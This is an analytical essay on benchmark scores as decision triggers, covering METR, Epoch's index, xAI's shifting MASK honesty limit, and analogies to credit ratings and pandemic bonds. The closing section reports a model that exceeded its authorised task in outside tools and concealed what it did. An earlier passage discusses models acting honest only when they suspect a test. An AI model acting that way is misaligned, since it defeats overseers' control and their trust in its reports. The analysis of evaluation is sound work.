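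In May, when METR added an early version of Mythos Preview, it warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. New tasks can fix that, but they also change the estimates for old models. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models themselves had not changed. A trigger set between GPT-5's old and new estimates would have fired five months after the model's release.

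METR's latest update came on 20 November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks make it possible to measure the upper end of the curve again, but only for work that somebody can grade, and the November results suggest that models are much weaker where judgement matters.

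### Joining old tests to new ones

A combined index can outlast any single benchmark because its makers can add harder tests as the old ones saturate. The Epoch Capabilities Index assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, using the values that best reproduce all the scores together.

Models scored on both an old test and a new one link the two. Suppose model A scores 50% on the old test, and model B scores 88% on the old test and 50% on the new one. If both curves have slope *k*, B is about 2/*k* units more able than A, and the new test is harder than the old one by the same amount. Model C, which has only been run on the new test, can then be placed on the same scale as A. The link fails if no model has an informative score on both tests, or if the new test measures a different ability.

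Critics object that the units of such an index are arbitrary. Doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every slope would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would adding 100 to every ability and difficulty. Epoch AI therefore has to choose two fixed points for the scale. In its table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150, so one index point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

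An AI index, like the Celsius scale, is set by two chosen points. Physicists can check in other ways that a degree near freezing is the same size as a degree near boiling, but the claim that two ten-point gains on an AI index are equal depends on the logistic curve and the mix of tests. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. That is good evidence that the newer models gained faster on these tests, but weaker evidence that ability itself grew more than twice as fast.

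A trigger can still work when the units are arbitrary, because rescaling the scores and the threshold together leaves the same models above the threshold. Choosing the threshold is harder, because nobody knows what a model that scores 165 can do. Astra's overall score of 166 also combines different levels of ability. Lee gives it 170 on a mathematics version of the index and 164 on the software version.

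The error is growing here too. The 90% interval was 3.6 points wide for GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The wider interval equals about five and a half months of progress. Saturated tests probably explain part of the increase, and some of the rest may come from scores moving further from the fixed point at 150. Past scores can also change when new results are added. GPT-5.6 Sol has a score of 161.06 in Epoch AI's table and 162 in Lee's later comparison.

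### Can an institution predict the crossing date?

An institution could compensate for late scores by forecasting when a model will cross the threshold and preparing in advance, but recent forecasts have been discouraging, even from people who know the measurements well. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40. By early March, when Opus 4.6 was at roughly 12 hours, she considered that forecast much too low. Two months later, METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so its existing tasks could not be used to determine whether a model had reached her central forecast.

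Users of Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, did no better at forecasting Tier 4 scores. In February 2026, traders in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* market put the chance of a score of 90% or more by year-end at 4%. The estimate was still 4% in the May figures, less than four months before Astra scored 97.6%. The low estimates are understandable, since the June corrections raised the highest score a model could reach.

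A logistic curve through Gemini 3 Pro's 19% in November and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% in March would have given an earlier date. It reaches 90% around the end of December 2026, four months after the actual crossing. But with only 48 problems, those two scores leave the curve's growth rate very uncertain. If their random errors are independent, raising the growth rate by one standard error moves the date to September 2026, and lowering it by the same amount moves it to October 2027.

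The choice of growth curve adds more uncertainty. The reanalysis of METR's data finds that several curves fit about equally well but give different forecasts. It also argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by a factor of about ten, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, but this error shifts the forecast dates by no more than about a year.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon doubled every 8 months, but by February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the revised trend too. For an agency whose threshold was three doublings away, the first revision alone would have shortened the expected wait from 24 months to 14.

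Cotra, the Manifold traders and AISI all expected slower progress than occurred, but their errors aren't independent. The same burst of progress surprised them all, and a slowdown would make their forecasts look too bold. An institution therefore shouldn't simply add a correction for past pessimism. It can still use the early end of a forecast to decide when to begin preparing, as long as the preparation is easy to undo. A predicted date is too uncertain to trigger a costly decision by itself.

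### Ruling a danger out

When a model fails an easy version of a dangerous task, such as the Carnegie Endowment's quick question tests, that is good evidence that it can't do the real task. Once every leading model passes the easy version, evaluators lose that reassurance.

Suppose one new model in five is dangerous and 98% of dangerous models pass the test. When the test is new, 30% of harmless models also pass. General progress later raises that share to 95%.

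| | Chance the model is dangerous if it fails | Chance the model is dangerous if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| New test | 0.7% | 45% |
| Saturated test | 9% | 21% |

When a model passes the saturated test, the evaluator's estimate of the chance that it is dangerous stays almost exactly at the original 20%. A failure still lowers the estimate, but only about one model in 23 fails. The share of dangerous models could also have risen since the original estimate, and the test would not show it.

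OpenAI went through this change with Astra in under a month. On 7 August it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability, which under its framework includes building working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help. It tightened security for that reason, before anyone had shown that Astra could do this. By launch day it had concluded that Astra had this ability. Its evidence included expert-led tests in which Astra, without safeguards, used unknown flaws to take control of hardened browsers.

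On ExploitBench, where models turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. OpenAI worried that the models had seen these flaws before, so it built another version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that version and Sol 5.5%. Astra's perfect score on the original test could not show the upper limit of its ability, but the newer version left room to measure improvement in later models.

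Failures on the hardest tests still give some reassurance, though less than one might expect. If a model fails all ten independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could be as high as 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) at 95% confidence. An attacker who can make a hundred attempts would probably succeed at least once even if the rate were much lower.

Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, argued on an Epoch AI podcast that even a test on which models score 100% on the day it comes out is valuable, because it shows what they can now do. He is right, at least for tasks like those on the test. But a high score doesn't show that models can do work in general. Hong found that the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index both fell short of its staff's standard. A high score also doesn't help a regulator who needs evidence that a model *cannot* do something.

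Tom Adamczewski, an Epoch AI engineer, said on the same podcast that the world would be much worse off if every benchmark were saturated, and that whoever had the one unsaturated test would hold something very valuable. He built MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models recreate existing programs without seeing their code. He meant it to be very hard, but models had solved many of its early tasks before its release.

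A regulator that relies on failures therefore needs the next test ready before models master the current one. At FrontierMath's average pace, a score rises from 50% to 80% in about three months. Burnham described benchmarks that need six months of work on basic infrastructure before they have a single sample task. Someone who starts building such a test when the old one reaches 50% will finish about three months after the old one passes 80%. Burnham suggests trying a few hard tasks on current models first, which at least shows early whether the new test will be hard enough.

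## What happens to a test once a decision depends on it

Once a decision depends on a test score, the people who train the model, run the test or write the rule for the decision have a reason to change the score, the test or the rule. For about ten months, xAI, which makes the Grok models, tied their release to a public test of lying. Its documents show changes to the score, then the test and finally the rule.

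### Goodhart's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

For a trigger, the relationship that matters is *p*(*s*), the chance that a model with score *s* is dangerous. Suppose researchers estimate it from models whose developers had no stake in the score. Goodhart's law predicts that the estimate will be wrong for later models whose developers do have a stake, and usually too optimistic. Take a test of how often a model lies:

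rate on the test = rate in real use + test-specific part.

The test-specific part of a score covers anything that affects the test but not real use, such as the wording of the questions. At first it might average zero, so a model that lies 60% of the time on the test also lies about 60% of the time under similar pressure elsewhere. If the developer then trains the model on situations that resemble the test, the test rate might drop to 40% while the rate in real use drops only to 55%. Before that training, a test score of 40% would have meant that a model lied about 40% of the time in real use.

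Even if nobody cheats, releasing whichever of several model versions passes the test can have a similar effect, as with private testing on Arena.

Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and some tests are less susceptible to it than others. If the only practical way to break into a simulated network is to be good at hacking, training a model for that test will improve its hacking skills. Honesty tests are more susceptible because a model can learn to recognize questions about honesty without becoming more honest.

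Training to the test changes what a score means while the test and the threshold stay the same. Changing the test can make old and new scores incomparable even if the test keeps its name, and changing the rule can leave a valid score with no consequences. xAI controlled its models, its version of the test and its rule, so it could do any of these.

### A limit on lying

In its *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) made deployment conditional on a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a set of 1,000 questions. The tester first questions the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then asks neutrally what it believes, and compares the two answers. The model counts as lying if it holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

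In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. Refusals and evasive answers don't count as lies, so a model with a 45% dishonesty rate is not necessarily honest the other 55% of the time.

xAI had used the 50% figure as an example in a draft six months before August, alongside ten other example thresholds. The draft was meant for models not yet in development, and its thresholds were placeholders, written as "X%" with a suggested value. Several suggested values were lower than existing models' scores. For a test of hazardous biology knowledge, xAI suggested 65% and noted that the older GPT-4 had scored 82.2%. For a test of practical virology, it suggested 15%, when the best models had reached 35.4%.

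The limits in xAI's draft make more sense if they apply to what a model reveals with its safeguards on, because xAI could not have limited what its models know to that degree without making them worse. xAI wrote that safeguards are adequate only if scores stay within the limits, but it never specified the test conditions. Grok 4's later score of 87% on the biology test is therefore not evidence that it broke the draft's limits, since xAI ran that test with safeguards removed. The final framework kept only the MASK figure from the draft's examples and added a limit of 1 in 20 on how often a model answers restricted biology and chemistry questions.

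Grok 4 was already on the market, and Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, had criticised its release in July. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, has the same date as the framework and gives a MASK rate of 43%. xAI therefore published the first public score at the same time as the limit, although the 50% figure predates both.

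These are the rates xAI has published since then:

| Date of model card | Model | Dishonesty rate | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Grok 4 | 43% | MASK |
| 26 August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | MASK |
| 19 September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | MASK |
| 19 September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | MASK |
| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% | MASK |
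| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 46% | MASK |
| 7 April 2026 | Grok 4.20, single agent | 27% | Modified MASK |
| 14 July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |
| 12 August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified |

### Over the limit within a week

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% six days after the limit was introduced. Random error can't explain a result 22 points over the limit. xAI released the model anyway, reasoning that few people would use a coding tool as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". It suggested that the result might be partly due to its safety training, which teaches the model to answer anything that isn't clearly a prohibited request.

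That is a reasonable argument about risk, but the limit had no exception for coding tools. The framework's closing section allows the expected benefits of a release to outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark. xAI could have invoked that clause, but the model card doesn't mention it or the limit.

Whether Grok 4 Fast passed depended on details the rule left out. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that the model lied 47% of the time with reasoning and 63% without it. Customers could use either mode. When xAI added a few lines telling the model to be truthful, the rates fell to 21% and 54%. Both before and after this change, the model passed with reasoning and failed without it.

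To its credit, xAI put the higher figures in its main results, because the prompt it deployed lacked the instructions. An honesty instruction improves the model if every customer's copy gets it, but if only the tested copy does, the score describes a product that nobody uses. The same model card is confusing on this point, since it also describes an honesty instruction as a safeguard that xAI had implemented in Grok 4 Fast.

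### Forty-nine per cent

Grok 4.1 Thinking came closest to the limit. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives it a rate of 49%, which meets the condition as written. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 52%. A model with a true rate of 50% would score 49% or less about a quarter of the time.

If the rule concerns only MASK's own questions, and variation in the model's answers makes up half the variance, the interval narrows to 47–51%, which still includes the 50% limit. A score of 49% would need roughly 9,600 questions to be significantly below 50%.

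xAI could have allowed for this with a margin. To give a model at exactly 50% no more than a 5% chance of passing, it would have had to demand a score of 47.4% or less. Grok 4 would have passed and Grok 4.1 Thinking would have failed.

A rule with a single limit also doesn't register a change for the worse if both scores pass. Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49% and Grok 4 scored 43%, a gap of about 2.7 standard errors, so Grok 4.1 Thinking probably did lie more on this test. xAI writes that training the model to be honest lowered its rate of lying, which can be true if the comparison is with the same model before that training.

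In the same model card, xAI corrected an error in how it had run a safety test other than MASK. The test consists of harmful requests in six languages that a model should refuse, but xAI had run only the English ones for previous model cards. Grok 4.1 Thinking answered 7% of the full set, whereas xAI had reported 0% for Grok 4. xAI warned readers not to compare the two figures directly. This change is easy to classify as a repair because xAI explained the error and correcting it made its newest model look worse.

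### A new test, then a new rule

xAI (2025) kept the MASK limit in the same words when it revised its framework on 30 December. The test changed first. In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a rate of 27% on "a modified version" of MASK without describing the modification. xAI printed the score next to Grok 4's 43% and called the new model significantly more honest. But 43% is also Grok 4's score on the original test, so it is unclear whether xAI ever ran Grok 4 on the modified one. A drop of 16 points is far too large to be chance. It could come from a more honest model, an easier test or both.

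xAI also offered Grok 4.20 in a mode where several copies of the model work together. It gave no MASK score for that mode, because the test replaces the instructions that each copy needs to do its part. This is a legitimate technical problem, but it left the company with a release condition that it could not check for part of its product.

xAI (2026) then changed the rule. Its new framework, which took effect on 30 June, contains no numerical threshold and does not mention MASK. A model's risks must still be acceptable before release, but the decision now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the tests were. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 eight days later.

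SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports a rate of 0.67% on the MASK-Rectified test and describes the result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The new grading no longer counts an answer as a lie when the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role, because it is then not asserting a real belief.

This is a sensible reason. An actor who says "I am the King of Denmark" is not lying, and a model told to act as a zoo's marketing assistant may not be lying either. But a tourist who believes the chatbot and drives to San Diego to see a mammoth has still been misled. Whether role-play should count depends on whether the test is meant to measure the model's intentions or its effect on users, and xAI's original rule did not specify which.

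The new scores also make the old limit meaningless. Grok 4.6, at 1.90%, could lie 26 times as often and still pass a limit of 50%. An equally strict limit on the new test would have to be much lower, and running old models on that test would show how much lower. xAI has not published a MASK-Rectified score for Grok 4.1 Thinking, but if it were 3%, for example, the equivalent limit would be about 3%, and Grok 4.6 would pass by one point instead of 48.

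### Would a better score have meant less risk?

The harshest critics of the limit thought it was useless from the beginning. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong forum post from around the start of September 2025, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk xAI wanted to manage, losing control of an AI system. The test's instructions push the model towards a false claim, so a model that lies is mostly being too obedient. The dangerous case is a model that pursues its own goals, which might get an excellent score by behaving honestly whenever it suspects a test.

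The post adds that 50% would be far too high even on a relevant test. It also says that a low MASK rate would become less meaningful as developers optimised for it, which is an example of Goodhart's law. xAI had not replied when the author reposted the post on a blog a week later.

xAI had acknowledged part of the problem. It wrote in the August framework that a model which recognises a test may change its behaviour, intentionally or not. It also presented MASK as one example of a test it might use, and planned to add others with their own thresholds.

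If the critics are right, the later changes are harder to condemn, because dropping a limit that never measured the risk made nobody less safe. A commenter on the LessWrong post made the same argument xAI later made for regrading, that models know they are not zoo employees. The comment came long before the new grading, from someone with no apparent stake in Grok's scores, which is decent evidence that the fault was real.

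Outsiders lost the ability to catch a breach. By comparing two public numbers, the post's author could show that Grok Code Fast 1 had exceeded the limit, but no one can do that with an overall judgment. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model is below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. The public framework refers to thresholds and risk tiers but gives no values for them, so readers cannot check this claim.

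### Bets that settle on a leaderboard

People who bet on leaderboards have had to write more careful rules, because an ambiguous rule costs somebody money. On Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, monthly contracts in 2025 paid out according to which company had the highest-rated model on Arena's text leaderboard. Arena can calculate its ratings with or without "style control", a correction for voters' tendency to prefer long and heavily formatted answers. It made the corrected ranking the default in 2025.

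Polymarket's later contracts specified the rating with style control switched off, so they kept settling on the older method while the leaderboard showed the corrected ranking by default. Someone who bet on the top model in the default ranking without reading the terms could have backed the wrong company.

The contracts also specified the web page, the time to check it and a way to break ties. By contrast, "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" leaves open the version of the test, the model's reasoning mode and instructions, and the number of runs. Precise wording protects a rule from a change in the default method, but only while the operators keep publishing scores under the old one. It also doesn't help if the old method was worse, because a safety rule has to keep tracking a danger, while a contract only has to determine who gets paid under its terms.

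### Credit ratings in financial regulation

Finance has the longest record of using private scores in public rules. A credit rating is an agency's grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1936, US regulators barred banks from buying bonds rated speculative in the recognised rating manuals. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission began using ratings from agencies it recognised to decide how much capital brokers needed, and many other rules followed.

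The agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. By the 1970s they were charging the companies whose bonds they rated, so a borrower that disliked one agency's rating could hire another.

Regulation made a high credit rating valuable in itself. Under US rules that applied from 2002, a bank with $100 million of ordinary home loans needed about $4 million of capital. A bank with $100 million of securities backed by such loans needed $1.6 million if the securities had one of the top two grades. Banks therefore had a strong reason to turn loans into highly rated securities, and the rating agencies' published methods helped them work out what would qualify. They could adjust the mix of loans, and the order in which investors took losses, until a security just reached the grade they wanted.

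Moody's gave its highest rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the commission that Congress set up to investigate the financial crisis. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the securities it had given that rating in 2006.

Ratings of ordinary companies held up much better than ratings of securities. A manufacturer can't easily redesign its whole business to suit a rating formula, but a bank can redesign a security in an afternoon. AI models are more like securities in this respect, because a developer can retrain a model, change its instructions or add a filter within days and then run the test again.

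Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which required federal agencies to find every rule that relied on credit ratings and replace the ratings with another standard. The work took years. For bank investments, the regulator now required that the risk of default be low and that the bank expect full and timely repayment. To set the capital that banks hold against securities backed by loans, regulators adopted a formula whose inputs include the share of loans in arrears and the losses other investors would absorb first.

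Both replacements have drawbacks. The description is harder to check than a letter grade, and banks can optimise for the formula too. But the formula relies less on an agency's opinion because it uses facts about the loans themselves. International banking standards still allow countries to use ratings, so regulators elsewhere did not all draw the same conclusion.

xAI's move from a number to an overall judgment resembles the first of these replacements. The important difference is who made the change. Congress and the regulators rewrote rules for other people's businesses, and they did it in public with stated reasons. xAI rewrote a rule that applied only to itself.

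### When is a revision a repair?

Revising a test repairs it if the new score better measures what the rule is meant to address and the threshold changes to keep the rule as strict as before. A revision that mainly lets a model pass is an evasion. A company's motives are weak evidence of which it is, because a company can benefit from fixing a real fault.

The direction in which a score moves after a test is corrected doesn't show whether the corrections were biased. When OpenAI and others found coding tests that rejected correct answers, fixing those tests was bound to raise scores. But looking only for errors that push the score one way can bias the result. Suppose a model lies on 490 of 1,000 questions, and the grader counts 50 honest answers as lies and misses 50 real lies. The errors cancel out, so the reported rate is still 49%. If the company corrects only the false accusations, the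 reported rate drops to 44%, even though every correction was right.

The change xAI describes for MASK-Rectified can only remove lies from the count. xAI may also have searched for lies that the original grading missed, but it hasn't published anything about that.

Outsiders could judge most revisions from a fairly short record. This is how xAI's looks for MASK:

| What outsiders need | What xAI has published |
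|---|---|
| The reason for the change | Given for MASK-Rectified, not for the modified version of April 2026 |
| The new questions or grading instructions | A one-sentence description for MASK-Rectified |
| Older models' scores on the new test | Only Grok 4.5's, next to Grok 4.6's |
| New models' scores on the old test | None since Grok 4.1 |
| The number of questions and runs | 1,000 questions for the original, nothing for the later versions |
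| Earlier figures after a correction | Not given |

The number of questions is missing. One run on 1,000 questions can give a rate of 0.6% or 0.7% but never 0.67%, so xAI must have used a different number of questions or averaged several runs. Without knowing which, nobody can work out how much of the rise from 0.67% to 1.90% might be chance.

The last row refers to Grok 4.6, whose model card SpaceXAI revised five days after publishing it. The revision includes a list of changes, one of which is a correction to the MASK result. Listing changes is good practice, but the list omits the original figure, so a reader who has only the new document can't tell whether the correction was a tenth of a point or ten points.

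Even a clearly justified correction can go unrecorded. In an earlier version of the Grok 4.5 model card, SpaceXAI gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 0.0% on a hacking test, with a note that the model had refused to take part. The revised card gives 78.1%, from a test without safeguards. The new figure measures ability much better, and the change helped a competitor. But the revised card does not list its changes, so only someone who had kept the old file would know about this one. Epoch AI sets a better example with its public log of FrontierMath corrections, which states how many problems it fixed and removed.

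The most useful entries in the table are probably the scores of old and new models on both versions of the test. Getting them for MASK would take only a few thousand extra questions, a small expense for a company that trains frontier models. If Grok 4 still scored near 43% under the old grading and Grok 4.5 scored near 1%, most of the improvement would come from the model. Most of it would come from the change in the test if Grok 4 also scored near 1% under the new grading.

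xAI dropped the limit eight days before Grok 4.5 came out, and outsiders don't know whether it had already tested the model on MASK by then. The timing doesn't prove why xAI made the change. A company can avoid this doubt by announcing a revision before it tests the next model, or by applying the old rule to any model it has already tested.

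## Whether governments, insurers and firms would act too early, too late or on noise

Even if nobody tampers with a test, an institution has to decide where to set its threshold. Acting against a harmless model wastes time and money, while ignoring a dangerous one could lead to deaths. The best threshold depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other, how common dangerous models are, and how well the score separates them from safe ones.

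### Where to put the threshold

Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Suppose that, after seeing the score, an institution puts the probability that the model is dangerous at *p*. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, because the action is wasted if the model is safe. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is therefore cheaper when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

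*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing a dangerous model does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the institution should act once the probability of danger exceeds 10%, even though about nine in ten models just above that threshold would be safe.

To turn this probability into a score, the institution needs to know how safe and dangerous models score. Take an invented test on which safe models average 60 and dangerous ones 75. Both groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6, and one model in five is dangerous. Before the test, the odds of danger are 1 to 4. By Bayes' theorem, a score of *s* changes them to

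odds of danger = ¼ × e^(15(*s* − 67.5) / 36).

Here 15 is the gap between the two averages, 67.5 is their midpoint, and 36 is the variance. The institution should act when these odds exceed *F*/*M*. With a ratio of 1 to 9, the threshold is a score of about 65.6.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | False alarms (share of safe models) | Misses (share of dangerous models) |
|---|---|---|---|
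| 1 | 70.8 | 4% | 24% |
| 9 | 65.6 | 18% | 6% |
| 91 | 60.0 | 50% | 0.6% |

Using the threshold of 65.6 leads to smaller losses than acting against every model or never acting, even with an 18% false-alarm rate. Out of 100 models, it produces about 14 false alarms and one miss, a combined loss equal to 25 false alarms. The loss would equal 80 false alarms if institutions acted against every model, and 180 if they never acted.

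In a serious accident, a miss could plausibly cost nine times as much as a false alarm. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if a single incident could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. If a dangerous model had a one in ten chance of causing a $1 billion loss, missing it would cost $100 million on average, about nine times the cost of an $11 million false alarm. If the loss were certain, the ratio would be 91, and the best threshold would be the average score of a safe model. With stakes that high, a test of this quality can only show which models need a closer look.

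The ratio also depends on how much of the damage the decision-maker expects to bear. An honest developer that expects to bear only a ninth of it would treat the two errors as equally bad and choose a threshold of 70.8, which would miss 24% of dangerous models instead of 6%.

### Biased scores and late scores

If contamination inflates every score by four points without the institution knowing, false alarms at a threshold of 65.6 rise from 18% to about 40%, while misses fall to 1%. If poor elicitation instead lowers every score by four points, false alarms fall to 6% and misses rise to 18%. The total cost per 100 models rises from 25 to 34 with inflated scores and to 37 with lowered ones, so underestimating ability is slightly worse here.

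An institution that knows the size and direction of the bias can move its threshold by the same amount. If it knows only that scores are off by four points, with either direction equally likely, the best threshold drops by about one point, to about 64.5. The drop is smaller than the error because a lower threshold also produces more false alarms.

Delay is a different problem. Suppose a dangerous model is equally likely to do its harm on any day of its first year, and the institution can't act until three months have passed. A quarter of the dangerous models will have done their harm by then, so

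miss rate = 0.25 + 0.75 × (share of dangerous models below the threshold).

At a threshold of 65.6, the miss rate is 29%. Even if the institution sets the threshold at zero and acts against every model, the miss rate is 25%. The delay raises the best threshold slightly, to 66.2, because late action costs the same but prevents less harm.

The institution could act earlier by responding to weaker models. If scores rise by three points a month, acting three months earlier would require lowering its threshold by nine points, to 56.6. But 72% of safe models score above that, so most of its actions would be false alarms.

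### Governments

A government that relies on a public leaderboard would usually act too late on any particular model. Arena listed GPT-6 Astra 36 days after OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability. An agency that reviews scores once a year would take another six months on average, for a total delay of about seven months. If the harm is spread evenly over the first year, 60% of it would occur before the agency acted. With the quarterly schedule in the earlier timeline, the delay was 55 days, so 15% of the harm would occur before the agency acted. Reviewing scores more often would prevent far more misses than choosing a better threshold.

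The US government heard about Astra early, though not from a leaderboard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official on 7 August saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release. The article appeared almost four weeks before the public could use the model. A legal duty to report findings about such capabilities would give every government this head start without depending on a company's goodwill. Officials would still rely on the company's own tests, but they could start checking them before release.

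Rules that apply to the whole market have the opposite problem. If they rely on one test, they tend to be triggered early and by chance, or else they aren't sensitive enough. Suppose new duties take effect for all developers once any model scores 65.6. With ten safe models whose scores are independent, there is an 86% chance that at least one would trigger the rule. To cut that chance to 5%, the government would have to raise the threshold to 75.4. That is above the average score of a dangerous model, so the rule would miss any single dangerous model about half the time.

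### Insurers and the pandemic bonds

Insurers have long sold parametric insurance, which pays out on a measured number instead of a proven loss. Payment is quick because nobody has to inspect the damage. *Innovative health financing for refugees* describes a Caribbean facility that covers 17 countries against earthquakes, cyclones and heavy rain, and pays within two weeks.

The drawback is basis risk, the risk that the number and the loss don't match. According to the Center for Global Development, a contract may pay when nobody needs the money, or leave a severe crisis without enough funding. The World Bank's pandemic bonds became a well-known example of the second problem.

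After the 2014 Ebola crisis in West Africa showed how slowly aid arrives, the World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility. Investors bought bonds that paid high interest, 11.5% on the riskier ones according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020). If an outbreak met certain criteria, they would lose part of their money to poor countries. According to an early assessment, *Health as a “global public good”*, the design was attractive because the insurance could pay within days once an outbreak met the criteria, and because the criteria didn't explicitly depend on a country's politics or economy.

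The World Bank's pandemic bonds paid nothing for the Ebola outbreaks of 2018 and 2019 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank’s pandemic bond* reports that by 22 March 2020 the World Health Organization had counted 292,142 Covid-19 cases in 187 countries and territories, and 12,784 deaths. The bonds had still not paid out, because the criteria also covered how fast cases were growing in the countries the World Bank lends to, and the assessment period ran until 6 April.

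On 9 April, 100 days after the official start of the outbreak, the firm responsible for the calculation reported that the criteria for a pandemic bond payout had not been met (Euromoney's *Pandemic bond trigger failure shows flaws of relying on reporting*). GlobalCapital's *China’s Covid-19 clampdown scuppers pandemic bond payout* linked this to a slowdown in reported new cases. China's success in containing the virus had apparently held back money for countries where it was still spreading.

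Eight days later, all seven conditions had been met and the facility released $195.84 million (Meenan, *The future of pandemic financing*). The facility's steering body gave 31 March as the date the outbreak met the conditions. By then the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world total (Central Banking, *World Bank pays out after triggering pandemic bonds*). Countries that test few people report few cases, so the trigger partly measured testing capacity. The World Bank had transferred all the money by the end of September (World Bank, 2020), and it closed the facility the following April.

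Felix Stein of the University of Edinburgh told the Gulf Times that even the largest possible payout would have been "too expensive, too slow and too small". *The devil's in the detail*, a review of pandemic financing, reports that Lawrence Summers, a former chief economist of the World Bank, called the facility "an embarrassing mistake".

In the bonds' defence, Meenan points out that the payout was larger than all the public money invested in the facility. GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* blames the complicated criteria and notes that Mexican and Peruvian earthquake bonds have worked well. Earthquakes suit parametric insurance because instruments record them within minutes and the shaking causes the damage. A pandemic trigger relies on case counts, which vary depending on who counts the cases.

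A benchmark score is even less closely related to an insurer's losses than a case count is. If *ρ* is the correlation between the score and the losses, a payment that varies in proportion to the score can remove at most a share *ρ*² of the variance in losses. With a correlation of 0.5, the payment removes at most a quarter of the variance, which reduces the standard deviation by only 13%.

An insurance policy might pay a bank if the model behind its chatbot drops five points on a public leaderboard after an update. The update could make the chatbot misstate the bank's fees without changing the score, in which case the bank would lose money and get no payout. The score could also drop because the leaderboard replaced its questions, and the bank would be paid even though its chatbot worked as well as before. An insurer that relied on public scores would therefore mostly be acting on noise,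 meaning score changes that have little to do with its customers' losses.

A bank could do better with a number built to track its losses than with a leaderboard score. *Innovative health financing for refugees* describes African Risk Capacity, an insurance pool for African governments, which uses weather and crop data, information on vulnerable people and past costs to estimate the cost of responding to a disaster. It pays when that estimate passes an agreed level. The equivalent for a chatbot is the estimated cost of its errors, based on a test with the bank's own cases. With 1,000 cases, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points at an error rate of 1% and 0.5 at 3%, which is small enough to distinguish the two rates.

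### Firms and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer sees its test results before anyone else, so it can act in time. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had planned for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for how it reported its work to the user, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

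Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises the Wall Street Journal's report. OpenAI had expected the model to work much better without human help. In tests, however, the model took actions in outside tools that went beyond its task, without asking permission, and tried to hide what it had or hadn't done.

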